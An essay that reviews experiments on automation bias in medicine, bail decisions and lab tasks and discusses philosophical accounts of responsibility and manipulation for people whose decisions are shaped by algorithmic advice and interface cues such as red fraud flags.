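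An older experiment on mammograms allowed for this by letting participants build up trust. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. This is one of the largest effects in the literature, but like the Pakistani trial, the study compares good advice with bad.

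Most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases rather than live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is an exception, reporting a trial with real patients in which some physicians were given a chatbot's assessment. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the assessment, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely. But if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as a competent physician, the notes would look alike even if some physicians had stopped using their own judgement.

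### Good advice left unused

Neglect of advice gets less attention than automation bias, although it can do as much harm. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with a language model than with conventional resources alone, but they had no clear advantage over the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Goh and colleagues' work on treatment decisions. The doctors would have outperformed the model if they had kept their own correct answers and adopted the model's whenever only the model was correct.

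An earlier trial by Goh's group, from 2024, assigned 50 physicians to work with or without the language model GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model had to write their own questions, and some may never have seen the answers it gave the researchers, so the result does not show that they rejected good advice.

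People also leave decision aids unused. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of studies in clinics which found that practitioners used decision support on only 34.2 per cent of the occasions when it was available. He adds that a person with an aid seldom does better than the better of the two would alone. These findings count against the view that a recommendation on a screen automatically takes over the decision, but leaving an aid unused is different from weighing its advice and rejecting it.

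In the laboratory, researchers can make sure that participants see the advice. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played factory inspectors. Each saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it came from a batch of intact or defective items. Intact items were shorter on average. A small square showed a system's verdict by turning red or green. For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that an ideal inspector would have been right about 69 per cent of the time without help. The better of the two systems was right 87 per cent of the time.

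Students with the hard task should have relied almost entirely on the better system. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the best use of it would have left them a share of 12 per cent, but they kept 46 per cent. The two figures are comparable because agreement that would have arisen anyway lowers both. Even with the system's help, the students performed worse than the system alone, and they would have earned more points by clicking whatever the square indicated. They had 50 practice rounds with each system and learned after every round whether they had been right. A second experiment with 30 other students gave nearly the same share, 43 per cent.

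The second experiment also included a system that very rarely missed a defect but wrongly marked 65 per cent of intact items as defective. With this system, the students' share rose to 85 per cent, not far from the ideal of 73. They had noticed that a red square from it was weak evidence of a defect. The students could tell a useful system from a less useful one, so they were not ignoring machines in general, but they overestimated their own judgement when the system was much better than they were.

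In 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested how often people choose an algorithm's advice over a person's, and they describe the experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how people had done in a mathematics test from short personal profiles, a task similar to screening job applicants. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The estimates were almost identical, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept the estimate as it stood, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

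The students adjusted an estimate less often when it was labelled as the model's than when it was labelled as another person's, even though the numbers were practically the same. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct an estimate that was badly wrong than one that was slightly wrong, and when they did correct a bad one, they tended to change it less. This should worry a benefits agency that relies on its caseworkers to catch the worst errors more than the overall loss of accuracy, although a caseworker with the landlord's letter in the file has far more information than a student with a short profile.

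### When the judge was right to disagree

There is so far little evidence from courts that risk scores take over decisions. Dyevre (2026) reviews research on pretrial and sentencing decisions in *Man and Machine* and finds that AI aids have had at most modest effects on them. A modest effect could mean that judges think for themselves or that they stubbornly ignore good advice. We can't tell which without knowing whether the advice was good.

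A bail judge's errors are hard to count. A judge errs by releasing someone who then commits a crime, and also by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well if released. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if the judge had asked only for a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues chose at random which cases came with the algorithm's recommendation, so the groups with and without it should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on release. If the judge releases ten more such people in one group, about ten fewer of them face bail there. The researchers could therefore compare the judge's error rates with and without the tool, without knowing either rate.

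In Dane County, the judge's error rate was the same with or without the tool's recommendation. The study also estimated that the court would have made more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime if it had simply followed the tool, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results. So the judge, who went against the tool about a quarter of the time, did well to do so. These are interim data from one county, and a better tool might deserve more deference.

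### What changes reliance

Experience in the task partly protects people from following wrong advice. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists rated 45.5 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, more than twice the share of the least experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied residents in breast imaging and estimated that further training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90 per cent. That would reduce a 50 per cent chance of showing the bias to about 8 per cent. The study had only about 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

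Experience with a particular system may instead increase trust in it, since a run of correct suggestions is a reason to trust the next one. It is also unclear how much general training in AI helps. The physicians in Pakistan had completed their 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5 per cent of the time when a support system suggested it and 40 per cent when the system suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when using the system, whether or not it was right. Clinicians who check the advice only when they feel unsure may therefore fail to check it when it is wrong.

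There is little evidence that people resist bad advice better if they commit to an answer before seeing it. Everett and colleagues tested a language model as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered first, yet they gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the model was wrong. Answering first also gives people a reason to defend their answer even if it is wrong, and these physicians kept 61 of 171 wrong answers when the model was right.

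*AI Consilium* cites two experiments that cast doubt on explanations as a remedy. Designers usually propose explanations because a person who can see why a system reached its conclusion should be able to spot a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues found that recommendations from a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that adding pictures to explain the model's output did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

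The links to medical sources in Chanda's study suggest why this happens. When most of the physicians judging a question thought that at least one source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent when they thought that none did. It is therefore sensible to trust an answer that seems well supported. This fails in the few cases where the support is only apparent, which are the cases where a human check was supposed to help. An explanation helps more if it is easier to check than the answer. For example, the caseworker could verify "two changes of address in a year" in seconds, and it might lead her to the landlord's letter.

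Designers can also add friction, a step that makes accepting advice slower or less automatic. They could require a reason for every approval, for example, but this would delay the many correct approvals as well as the few mistaken ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more selective method. In the study, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which made serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half of the physicians saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's.

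The researchers computed the traffic light from the ratings of three other language models, so it gave physicians new information about which recommendations to doubt, and the improvement may not be due to presentation alone. Physicians who did better may have looked harder at the cases marked as doubtful, or they may have deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. Deferring to the light would improve their answers without making them rely more on their own judgement. Someone could also tune the same colours to increase acceptance of poor advice.

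Time pressure is the condition that matters most to the caseworker with thirty claims left, but none of these trials varied how much time participants had. It could increase or reduce the influence of advice. A person in a hurry may accept the flag because opening the file takes longer, or may never open the decision aid, as happened on most occasions in the clinics Meyer describes. Checking also takes time. In the trial of treatment decisions by Goh and colleagues, doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions but took longer over them. An office that introduces such a system to process more claims per hour is likely to leave its staff less time to notice mistakes.

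## Whether an influenced person can still respond to reasons

The experiments on cues and advice record what people decided. Concluding that someone is not to blame for a decision requires a further argument. Suppose the caseworker would have opened the landlord's letter if the same score had come with a grey flag instead of a red one. The argument would then run as follows.

1. The colour changed her decision, although it was no reason to stop the payment.
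2. When something that is not a reason changes a person's decision, that person was unable to respond to the reasons there were.
3. People are morally responsible for a decision only if they were able to respond to the reasons for and against it.
4. So the caseworker is not morally responsible for stopping the payment.

Whether the colour changed her decision is a factual question, and many philosophers accept the third premise. Most of the dispute is about whether a changed decision means she lost the ability to respond to reasons.

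### Determinism, manipulation and luck

In *Responsibility and Situationism*, Warmke asks whether this threat to responsibility is an old one in a new form. The old threat might be determinism, the thesis that at any time the universe has only one possible physical future. Incompatibilists hold that nobody would be responsible for anything if determinism were true. On this reading, the experiments support Spinoza's view that people believe they are free because they are aware of their actions but ignorant of the causes.

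Warmke replies, first, that situations may make an act more likely without making it inevitable, and second, that compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, still excuse those who act from compulsion or ignorance. Compatibilists could therefore object to how a flag produced a decision without objecting to determinism itself. One might add that determinism would threaten responsibility for every decision equally. If it excuses the caseworker who saw a red flag, it also excuses a colleague who saw a grey one and read the letter carefully.

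Coercion does not describe the caseworker's situation any better, because the caseworker had a "refuse" button. In *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, Brink uses the term "situational control" for freedom from pressure that leaves a person no reasonable alternative. A man who drives a getaway car because robbers have threatened his family lacks this control. Brink thinks even Milgram's volunteers had it, because they could have refused without suffering for it.

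Manipulation is subtler than coercion, and it can also excuse a person. But it usually requires a manipulator, and the smell of cinnamon rolls could make Leigh helpful even if nobody arranged it for that purpose. Warmke also thinks that manipulation undermines responsibility because it bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. If an accident could do the same, the damage to reasoning is a more basic problem than the presence of a manipulator.

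The remaining worry is that luck influences what people do. Cann and Blackwelder found in 1984 that people were twice as likely to help deliver some documents if they were asked just after leaving a public toilet. It was also luck that the caseworker's office bought software with red flags. But nobody ever has complete control over the situations they face. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Warmke quotes, agrees, and adds that a person who freely decides to collaborate in wrongdoing is normally still to blame. *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* draws a similar conclusion. Luck rules out responsibility only if responsibility requires total control, and the paper argues for the more modest requirement that a person be capable of doing the right thing for the right reasons.

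Warmke is not entirely sure what the threat is, and he allows that it may differ from case to case. He works from the assumption that if situations threaten responsibility, they do so by damaging the ability to respond to reasons. This is the most useful reading for algorithmic advice, because influence could damage that ability in one person but not in another.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

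In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divided responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons and judge whether they are sufficient, and reactivity, the ability to act on that judgement. David Brink and Dana Nelkin make much the same division, between cognitive and volitional competence. A person with a delusion may be unable to recognise a reason. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise that she ought to take her child to hospital but be unable to leave the house.

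Criminal law has treated the two parts differently. As Brink explains, the M'Naghten rule on insanity excuses only people who lacked the capacity to tell right from wrong. The Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal statutes, also excuses people whose mental illness left them without substantial capacity to conform their conduct to the law. Brink prefers the wider rule because knowing what is right is of little use to someone who cannot act on it.

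Both abilities come in degrees. Warmke describes a compulsive handwasher who can't stop for any ordinary reason but would stop if someone threatened her with a gun. Responding to that one reason doesn't make her responsible for washing her hands. He also describes a woman who deserves praise for giving to a charity for starving children, even though an equally good appeal for people with AIDS would not move her. Responsibility therefore requires responding to a wider range of reasons than the handwasher does, but not to every good reason, and nobody has said exactly how wide that range must be.

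### Three ways the flag could interfere

Warmke distinguishes three ways a situation could keep someone from responding to a reason. It could prevent her from learning a fact, from seeing that a fact she knows is a reason, or from acting on a reason she recognises.

Suppose the caseworker sees the flag, takes the matter as settled and never opens the letter. Because of the flag, she misses a fact in the letter. Warmke thinks this need not affect her ability to respond to reasons, just as a gold bar hidden behind the drywall in a person's bathroom does not affect his. Any excuse she has is the ordinary one of ignorance.

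Nelkin suggested to Warmke that the experiments might show that this ordinary excuse is much more common than people think. We would then be responsible for less than we suppose, even though our abilities were intact. This possibility matters when algorithms give advice, because a busy person who sees a score has a reason to stop reading.

Now suppose that the caseworker opens the letter and understands every word, but with the flag above it she sees only another attachment. It doesn't strike her that the letter explains the two moves and counts in favour of paying. Here the flag interferes with her receptivity. If she had instead wondered whether the letter was genuine and decided it was forged, she would have treated it as a possible reason, even if she judged it badly. Warmke thinks some of Milgram's volunteers may have had the same problem with receptivity, because they knew the man was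 in pain but did not see his pain as a reason to stop.

Finally, suppose she reads the letter, concludes that the payment should continue, and approves the stop anyway. Perhaps everyone in the office approves red flags and she cannot bring herself to be the exception. If the pressure really left her unable to refuse, it blocked her reactivity. If refusing meant filling in a ten-minute form and she wanted to go home, she was able to refuse and chose not to, and people do not usually accept that kind of weakness of will as an excuse.

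Marcela Herdova and Stephen Kearns add that a situation can also lead people to respond to something that isn't a reason. The caseworker might take the redness itself as a sign of guilt, as though the color meant the system was highly confident about this claimant.

All these caseworkers would leave the same entry in the log, an approval at 15.43. The experiments on medical advice have a similar limitation. In Chanda's study, the physicians who gave up a right answer had already read the question, so the model's wrong answer had not hidden the facts from them. Their change of answer doesn't show that they stopped treating those facts as reasons. A physician may reasonably count a usually reliable model's disagreement as evidence against her own view, and she is then responding to a reason, though in this case a misleading one.

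### Having a capacity and using it

The main reply to the argument is that influence usually affects how people use their capacity to respond to reasons, without removing that capacity. Brink defends this distinction by arguing that everyone who does wrong has failed to respond properly to some reason. If that failure were enough for an excuse, nobody could ever be to blame for doing wrong.

He takes an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt that he could have holed. We believe that Austin could have holed it because a golfer of his ability regularly holes putts like it. A single putt is not enough to judge ability, since a beginner can hole one by luck and Tiger Woods can miss one. The circumstances we imagine when judging what Austin could have done must also resemble the real ones. He would have holed the putt if he had first become as good as Woods, but that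 does not show that he could have holed it with the ability he had.

We test a person's capacity to respond to reasons in the same way, by asking what she would have done if the circumstances had been modestly different. Brink draws on Milgram's variations on his own experiment. The share of volunteers who gave the maximum shock fell from nearly two thirds to 30 per cent when they had to place the victim's hand on a metal plate, and to 20 per cent when the experimenter left the room and gave instructions from elsewhere. When volunteers chose the level of the shocks themselves, 95 per cent refused to go beyond the point where the victim protested. Each version used different people, but Brink argues that their behaviour is some evidence of what a typical obedient volunteer could have done.

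Warmke relies more on imagination. He asks whether the hurried seminarians would have walked past a man with an axe in his skull, and assumes that they would not. He concludes that the experiments give very little evidence of lost capacity and fairly good reason to think that people retain enough of it. His examples are less persuasive than he supposes, because his own handwasher would also respond to a sufficiently extreme reason. Stopping for the man with the axe doesn't show that a hurried student could respond to a man merely slumped in an alley. The test should use reasons about as strong as the one the student missed.

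Warmke calls his position "pessimistic realism". He is a realist because he thinks people are generally free and responsible despite the experimental findings. He is pessimistic because situations may affect people's agency in one of two ways. They may lead people to use intact abilities badly, as when a smell in the air determines whether someone helps a stranger. Or they may slightly narrow the range of reasons to which people can respond, without pushing them below the threshold for responsibility. For example, a caseworker who has seen a red flag might still notice a letter from a hospital but no longer notice one from a landlord. On either account, she remains responsible for stopping the payment, though her agency looks worse than she would like to think.

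### Lost capacity or poor use

The reply depends on distinguishing people who have lost the capacity to respond to reasons from people who have it but fail to use it. Warmke proposes a two-step test. We first ask whether the situation affected the capacity itself. If it did, we ask whether the person, with her capacity in that state, would still show a reasonable pattern of responses to different reasons. If she would, she is responsible. But Warmke notes that the first step requires us to know whether the capacity was affected, which is what we wanted to find out.

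Counting successes helps to some extent. Suppose a manager reviews 50 flagged files, each containing a document that clears the claimant. If the caseworker found the document and refused the stop in 40 of them, the natural conclusion is that she had the ability and failed to use it in the other ten. If she refused in only two, it is hard to believe that her ability was intact and she just happened not to use it 48 times. Brink requires that a person with a capacity succeed "on a regular basis", but he gives no figure, and it is hard to see how he could.

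Warmke accepts this objection. He thinks that if irrelevant features very often led people to ignore good reasons, it would be "tin-eared" to insist that they remained responsive to reasons merely because some underlying capacity had survived. He adds Derk Pereboom's example in which someone slips a man a drug that makes him much less attentive to others for half an hour, though not completely inattentive. The man keeps his usual capacities in an ordinary sense, yet the drug seems to give him some excuse. A caseworker could try the same defence. Unlike the man, who didn't know about the drug, she could see the flag, though she may have been unaware of its effect on her.

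*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) develops a criticism by Carolina Sartorio into a further objection to the idea that an unused capacity matters to responsibility. If the caseworker had a capacity that she didn't use, it seems to explain nothing about what she did, so it is unclear why it should affect her responsibility. Brink's wider theory suggests an answer, because he holds that blame is fair only if a person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. An unused capacity could matter in the way that an unlocked door matters to a man who stayed in a burning building. The door doesn't explain why he stayed, but it affects what we could have expected of him.

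### Which circumstances to hold fixed

Sartorio, in *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, raises a problem for any theory that tests a capacity by imagining different circumstances. She calls it the demarcation problem, and Warmke illustrates it with people in a hurry. Even if a hurried student would have stopped for the man in the alley when he had an hour to spare, that doesn't show he was able to respond while hurried, because the hurry may be what disabled him. But if we hold every circumstance fixed, we learn only that he walked past. Sartorio asks for a principle for deciding which circumstances to keep and which to change.

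The problem weakens some of the evidence from Milgram's variations. Removing the experimenter, or letting volunteers choose the shocks, shows how people respond to a victim's protests when the pressure is lower. The version with the metal plate is more useful because the experimenter stayed while the suffering became harder to ignore. Full obedience fell from nearly two thirds to 30 per cent. If contact with the victim never makes anyone more obedient, this fall suggests that about half of the fully obedient volunteers would have stopped under the same pressure if the reason had been more vivid, but it gives no such evidence about the other half.

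Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, thinks that the threat to responsiveness is real and that philosophers can largely meet it, but only by giving up some familiar assumptions about responsible agency. On his view, as Warmke explains it, a capacity to respond to reasons is relative to circumstances. To find out whether a hurried person could respond, we look at how he responds in similar situations when he is also hurried. Fischer and Ravizza do not restrict the comparison in this way. Herdova and Kearns, who defend the older view, point out that Vargas's view makes it more likely that a situation will undermine responsibility.

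Whether we should excuse the targeting officer could depend on this difference. Suppose that his headquarters runs exercises in which a database lists the target as a protected site. At his desk, with no alert on the screen, he finds the entry and refuses the strike in 18 exercises out of 20. When there is an alert and he has four minutes to decide, he does so in 3 out of 20. Someone who considers his conduct in general will say that he can recognise a protected site and act accordingly, so he failed to use a capacity that he had. On Vargas's view, the relevant figure is the one for alerts. It suggests that the officer lacked the capacity when he approved the real strike, although he had it that morning and would have it again the next day.

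It remains unclear which circumstances are similar enough. Suppose the officer also did 20 exercises with an alert and half an hour to decide, and found the entry in 15. His success rate is then 45 per cent across all the exercises with an alert (18 out of 40), but 15 per cent across those with an alert and four minutes. He looks unreliable if we count all the exercises with an alert, and incapable if we count only the four-minute ones. *A Critical Examination of Vargas's Agency Cultivation Model of Responsibility* objects that we can fill in the details of Vargas's test only after we have settled the questions it is supposed to answer. To choose between the officer's two figures, we already need a view on whether shortage of time excuses him.

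A partial solution is to vary the reasons while holding fixed whatever the person offers as an excuse. If the officer blames the alert and the time pressure, investigators should keep both and see whether he notices other facts that count equally strongly against a strike. If he notices a school on the image but not an entry in a database, he may have trouble searching for information, while his capacity to respond to reasons may be intact. This method tests the excuse he gives, but it doesn't show whether a shortage of time ought to excuse anyone.

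Sartorio's own proposal, from a 2016 book, is that responsibility depends on the actual sequence of events that led to the action, including whether the person was appropriately sensitive to reasons in that sequence. It does not rely on imagined circumstances. If the flag made the caseworker insensitive to a sufficient range of reasons that afternoon, she was not responsible, whatever she would have done on another day. According to Warmke, Sartorio relies on the idea that people respond to the absence of reasons as well as their presence. The caseworker may have approved the stop partly because the file contained no court order forbidding it. But any file lacks countless things, so this approach seems to need its own principle for deciding which absences count.

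### Full excuse and reduced blame

So far the question has been whether the caseworker and the officer are responsible at all. Many influenced people will be responsible but deserve less blame than usual. Brink represents the blame a person deserves as a product:

deserved blame = wrongdoing × responsibility

A justification reduces the wrongdoing to zero, because someone who had good enough reason for an act did nothing wrong. An excuse leaves the wrongdoing in place but lowers the person's responsibility, and a full excuse lowers it to zero. Blame can then be treated as wrongness multiplied by responsibility. If stopping an honest claimant's housing support has a wrongness of 10, and the caseworker's responsibility after thirty claims and a red flag is 0.4, she deserves 4 units of blame. A colleague who holds back a payment for a day out of spite might do a wrong of only 5, but with full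 responsibility he deserves 5 units. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula explains how the person who did more harm can deserve less blame.

Warmke prefers to say that people are either responsible or not, and that we then decide how much blame they deserve. This makes little practical difference for the caseworker, since Warmke also thinks that the influence of a situation can be a reason for milder blame. The disagreement matters more near the threshold. Brink treats responsibility as continuous there, though he accepts that courts may need a cut-off. Warmke needs a cut-off before he can weigh blame.

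John Doris and Dominic Murphy argued in 2007 that influences on soldiers should usually fully excuse them for wrongs committed in war, including some committed far from the fighting. Brink thinks this view excuses far too much. He accepts that combat can impair a soldier's ability to tell right from wrong or to act on the difference, because the soldier must decide instantly while exhausted and surrounded by noise. That could justify a full or partial excuse. Away from combat the impairment is smaller, so the excuse should be weaker. Even in battle, Brink would not excuse plainly wrong acts, such as torturing prisoners or deliberately attacking civilians.

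The officer at headquarters didn't knowingly attack a medical depot, so his mistake isn't of that kind. But nobody was shooting at him, and he had minutes to decide. Brink's reasoning therefore supports reduced blame more readily than a full excuse. Someone who follows Vargas and has seen the officer succeed in 3 of 20 exercises might well excuse him completely.

It is so hard to tell whether someone has lost the capacity to respond to reasons or has merely failed to use it that much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Doris and Murphy would presume that a soldier has an excuse. Brink answers that in criminal law the person who claims an excuse normally has to establish it, and that patterns of bad behaviour do not prove incapacity. The officer could offer the records of his exercises as evidence. The caseworker probably has no such records, because few offices would test how often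 their staff miss an honest claimant's letter.

Brink's approach also allows different responses to the same degree of responsibility. An authority can censure someone, declaring that she acted wrongly, without penalizing her. Censure alone might suit a caseworker who could have opened the letter but worked under conditions in which most of her colleagues would have missed it.

Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's theory cannot account for people who do not know that they are doing wrong. Two officers might be equally capable of understanding the rules that protect medical sites, but one knows the rules and breaks them, while the other has never learned them. If only capacity mattered, they would be equally to blame, which many people would find implausible. Responsibility must therefore depend on knowledge as well as capacity,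 and a decision-maker could have an excuse even when she is clearly able to respond to reasons.

### Entering the situation knowingly

A person who lacked control when she decided may have had it earlier, when she could have avoided the situation. Drunk drivers are the usual example. We blame a man for driving into a cyclist even if he was too drunk to brake in time, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would drive home. Duress law has a similar rule. Brink notes that the Model Penal Code denies the excuse to people who are responsible for being under duress. A man who joins a violent gang has a poor excuse when its members later threaten him into driving their getaway car.

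Suppose the officer has seen his exercise results and knows that he misses 17 of 20 protected sites when he has an alert and four minutes. He could ask for a second officer to check the databases. Instead he volunteers to approve strikes alone. Even if he then loses the capacity to respond to the entry for the charity's depot, he had that capacity when he volunteered, so we can blame him for volunteering.

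This reasoning requires that he knew or should have known of the risk, and that he had a reasonable alternative. The caseworker may not meet either condition. Her office chose the software and gave her thirty claims, and she might have lost her job if she had refused to work with red flags. Knowing that people tend to follow recommendations also gives less warning than knowing one's own record, because most people who hear about Milgram's volunteers believe that they themselves would have behaved better.

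Learning about an influence can help people resist it. Brink mentions that some of Milgram's volunteers later reported that the experiment had made them better able to resist authority when it conflicted with their conscience. But these were self-reports, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training. Even if a warning doesn't help a person resist an alert, it can give her a reason to change the conditions in which she sees it. The caseworker might open the attachments before she looks at the flag, if her screen allows it. Her excuse is weaker if she could easily have done so and knew why she should.

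It is less clear that the officer's earlier choice makes him fully to blame for the strike. By volunteering, he risked other people's lives, but he did not know that a depot would appear on his screen. Another officer with the same exercise results might volunteer and happen to receive only correct alerts. If the blame is for taking the risk, both officers deserve it equally, although only one has destroyed a store of medicines.

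## Influence that someone has designed

Suppose two benefits offices use the same fraud software with the same red flag, and their staff stop the same claims. In Leeds, red is just the colour that came with the program. In Hull, the supplier tested six colours on caseworkers and kept red because it led to the most stopped payments. Many people would still feel that someone had tricked the caseworkers in Hull, and would blame them less for their mistakes.

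If that feeling is right, the baseline argument has a problem, because somebody designs every screen, unlike the smell of a bakery, which nobody arranges to change what passers-by do.

### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. One proposal is that it bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message viewers never notice makes them buy a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) objects that the literal reading leaves out guilt trips and nagging, whose targets do think about what to do. A looser reading counts every influence that isn't a reason, but that would make dressing up for a date manipulative. Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by holding that a manipulator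 exploits a person's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly. On his view, the caseworker would still be reasoning when she discounted the landlord's letter, but someone would have arranged for her to reason that way.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, so it depends on the target's awareness rather than his rationality. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If his friends parade excellent martinis in front of him, he knows what they are doing and can take it into account, so they have tempted him but not manipulated him. Other friends know that he worries about his weight. Without telling him why, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated him, even though he made the better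 decision.

An influence can be hidden in this sense even when its target can see it. Smokers roughly understand why a cigarette packet carries a graphic warning, even if they know nothing about the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues argue that the warning would become a hidden influence if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce it so that smokers would take up drinking. Likewise, a caseworker in Hull sees the red flag, but she probably assumes that red means high risk. She doesn't know that the supplier chose the colour because of how many payments it stopped.

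The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that peer pressure and guilt trips happen in the open. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows about such an influence and can't resist it has been coerced, while someone who could resist it but doesn't has merely acted on a bad reason. This reply keeps the definition tidy but excludes some of the most familiar examples of manipulation.

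In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much interest in something that matters less. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. Defenders of the account disagree about whose standards determine whether a belief or emotion is faulty. In Noggle's version, the manipulator must regard it as faulty. A supplier that sincerely thinks its flags are nearly always right would therefore not be tricking the caseworker, even though the caseworker would end up with the same false belief as if the supplier had lied.

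Trickery doesn't cover nagging or emotional blackmail, so several philosophers also include pressure, which attaches a bad consequence to an option without removing it. For example, a doctor pressures a patient when he lets her see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug.

Three cues serve as tests for the accounts. The first is a default, with "stop payment" already selected on the screen for every flagged claim. The second is the red flag. The third is a personalised prompt, "Two more claims and you reach today's target", which the software displays when the caseworker's past behaviour suggests that she is about to open an attachment.

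| Account | Default setting | Red flag | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reasoning | Manipulative if she confirms it out of habit, but not if she takes it as her office's advice | Manipulative if the colour affects her without entering her thinking | Probably not, since she thinks about the target and wants to reach it |
| Hidden influence | Not if she can guess why the office chose it | Manipulative in Hull, where the supplier's purpose is secret | Manipulative, because she doesn't know how the software picks the moment |
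| Trickery | Manipulative if it falsely suggests that someone has reviewed the claim | Manipulative if it suggests near-certainty when one flag in four is right | Manipulative if it is meant to draw her attention from the file to the target |
| Pressure | Manipulative if changing it means filling in a ten-minute form | Not by itself | Manipulative if falling short of the target would cost her something |

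The prompt resembles messages that Uber sent to drivers who were about to stop work, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" Susser and colleagues don't think these were manipulative, because the drivers could see what the company wanted and the messages were not closely targeted. They would worry if a company secretly timed such messages to the days when a driver's bills were due.

The verdicts depend so much on detail that it may not be worth waiting for a definition. Shlomo Cohen doubts that one exists, and Anne Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence is objectionable. For human control, the objectionable feature is that a cue makes the caseworker worse at responding to the letter. A hidden influence need not do that, as the secretly posted articles show, but an open one can, for example when she knows exactly why the refusal form is so long and is still too tired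 to fill it in.

Judging a supplier's conduct also requires different evidence from excusing a caseworker's mistake. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation occurs only if it succeeds, which is often impossible to establish. They therefore assess manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. The office in Hull could condemn its supplier's colour trial on that basis without showing that it affected any particular decision. A caseworker who wants to be excused for a particular mistake needs evidence that the trial influenced that decision, especially as nudges seem to have little effect on average.

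### Influence that nobody can avoid

Defenders of nudges point out that designers can't avoid influencing people. A flag must have some colour, and a surgeon must describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The shove isn't justified just because some bumping was inevitable.

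The story is a good reply to a designer who says that influence was inevitable, but it doesn't show that deliberate influence reduces a person's control more than accidental influence does. The rival is left on the platform whether Jones shoved him or stumbled into him. Likewise, the caseworkers in Leeds and Hull had the same chance of noticing the letter. Those in Hull have a complaint against their supplier that those in Leeds lack, but they are no less able to do their job.

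Susser and colleagues give the difference more weight. They argue that manipulation must be intentional, because people expect hidden causes to affect them but don't expect other people to meddle in their decisions. They also accept the premise of the baseline argument, that no one decides entirely free of influence. In their view, a person governs herself if she treats her own reasons as authoritative while knowing that much else has shaped her, and meddling takes that authority from her. But their argument about accidents concerns whether a person feels she is the author of her decisions, and a caseworker in Hull who never hears of the colour trial will feel the same as her colleagues in Leeds.

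The purpose behind an influence affects what it is likely to do. If twenty offices pick their colours arbitrarily, some colours will make staff a little too suspicious of claimants and others a little too trusting, and the errors may partly cancel out. A supplier that tests colours and keeps the one with the most stops will push all twenty offices in the same direction, and can repeat the test next month. These differences are missing from the baseline argument, which compares a designed influence with the mixture of influences that was there before.

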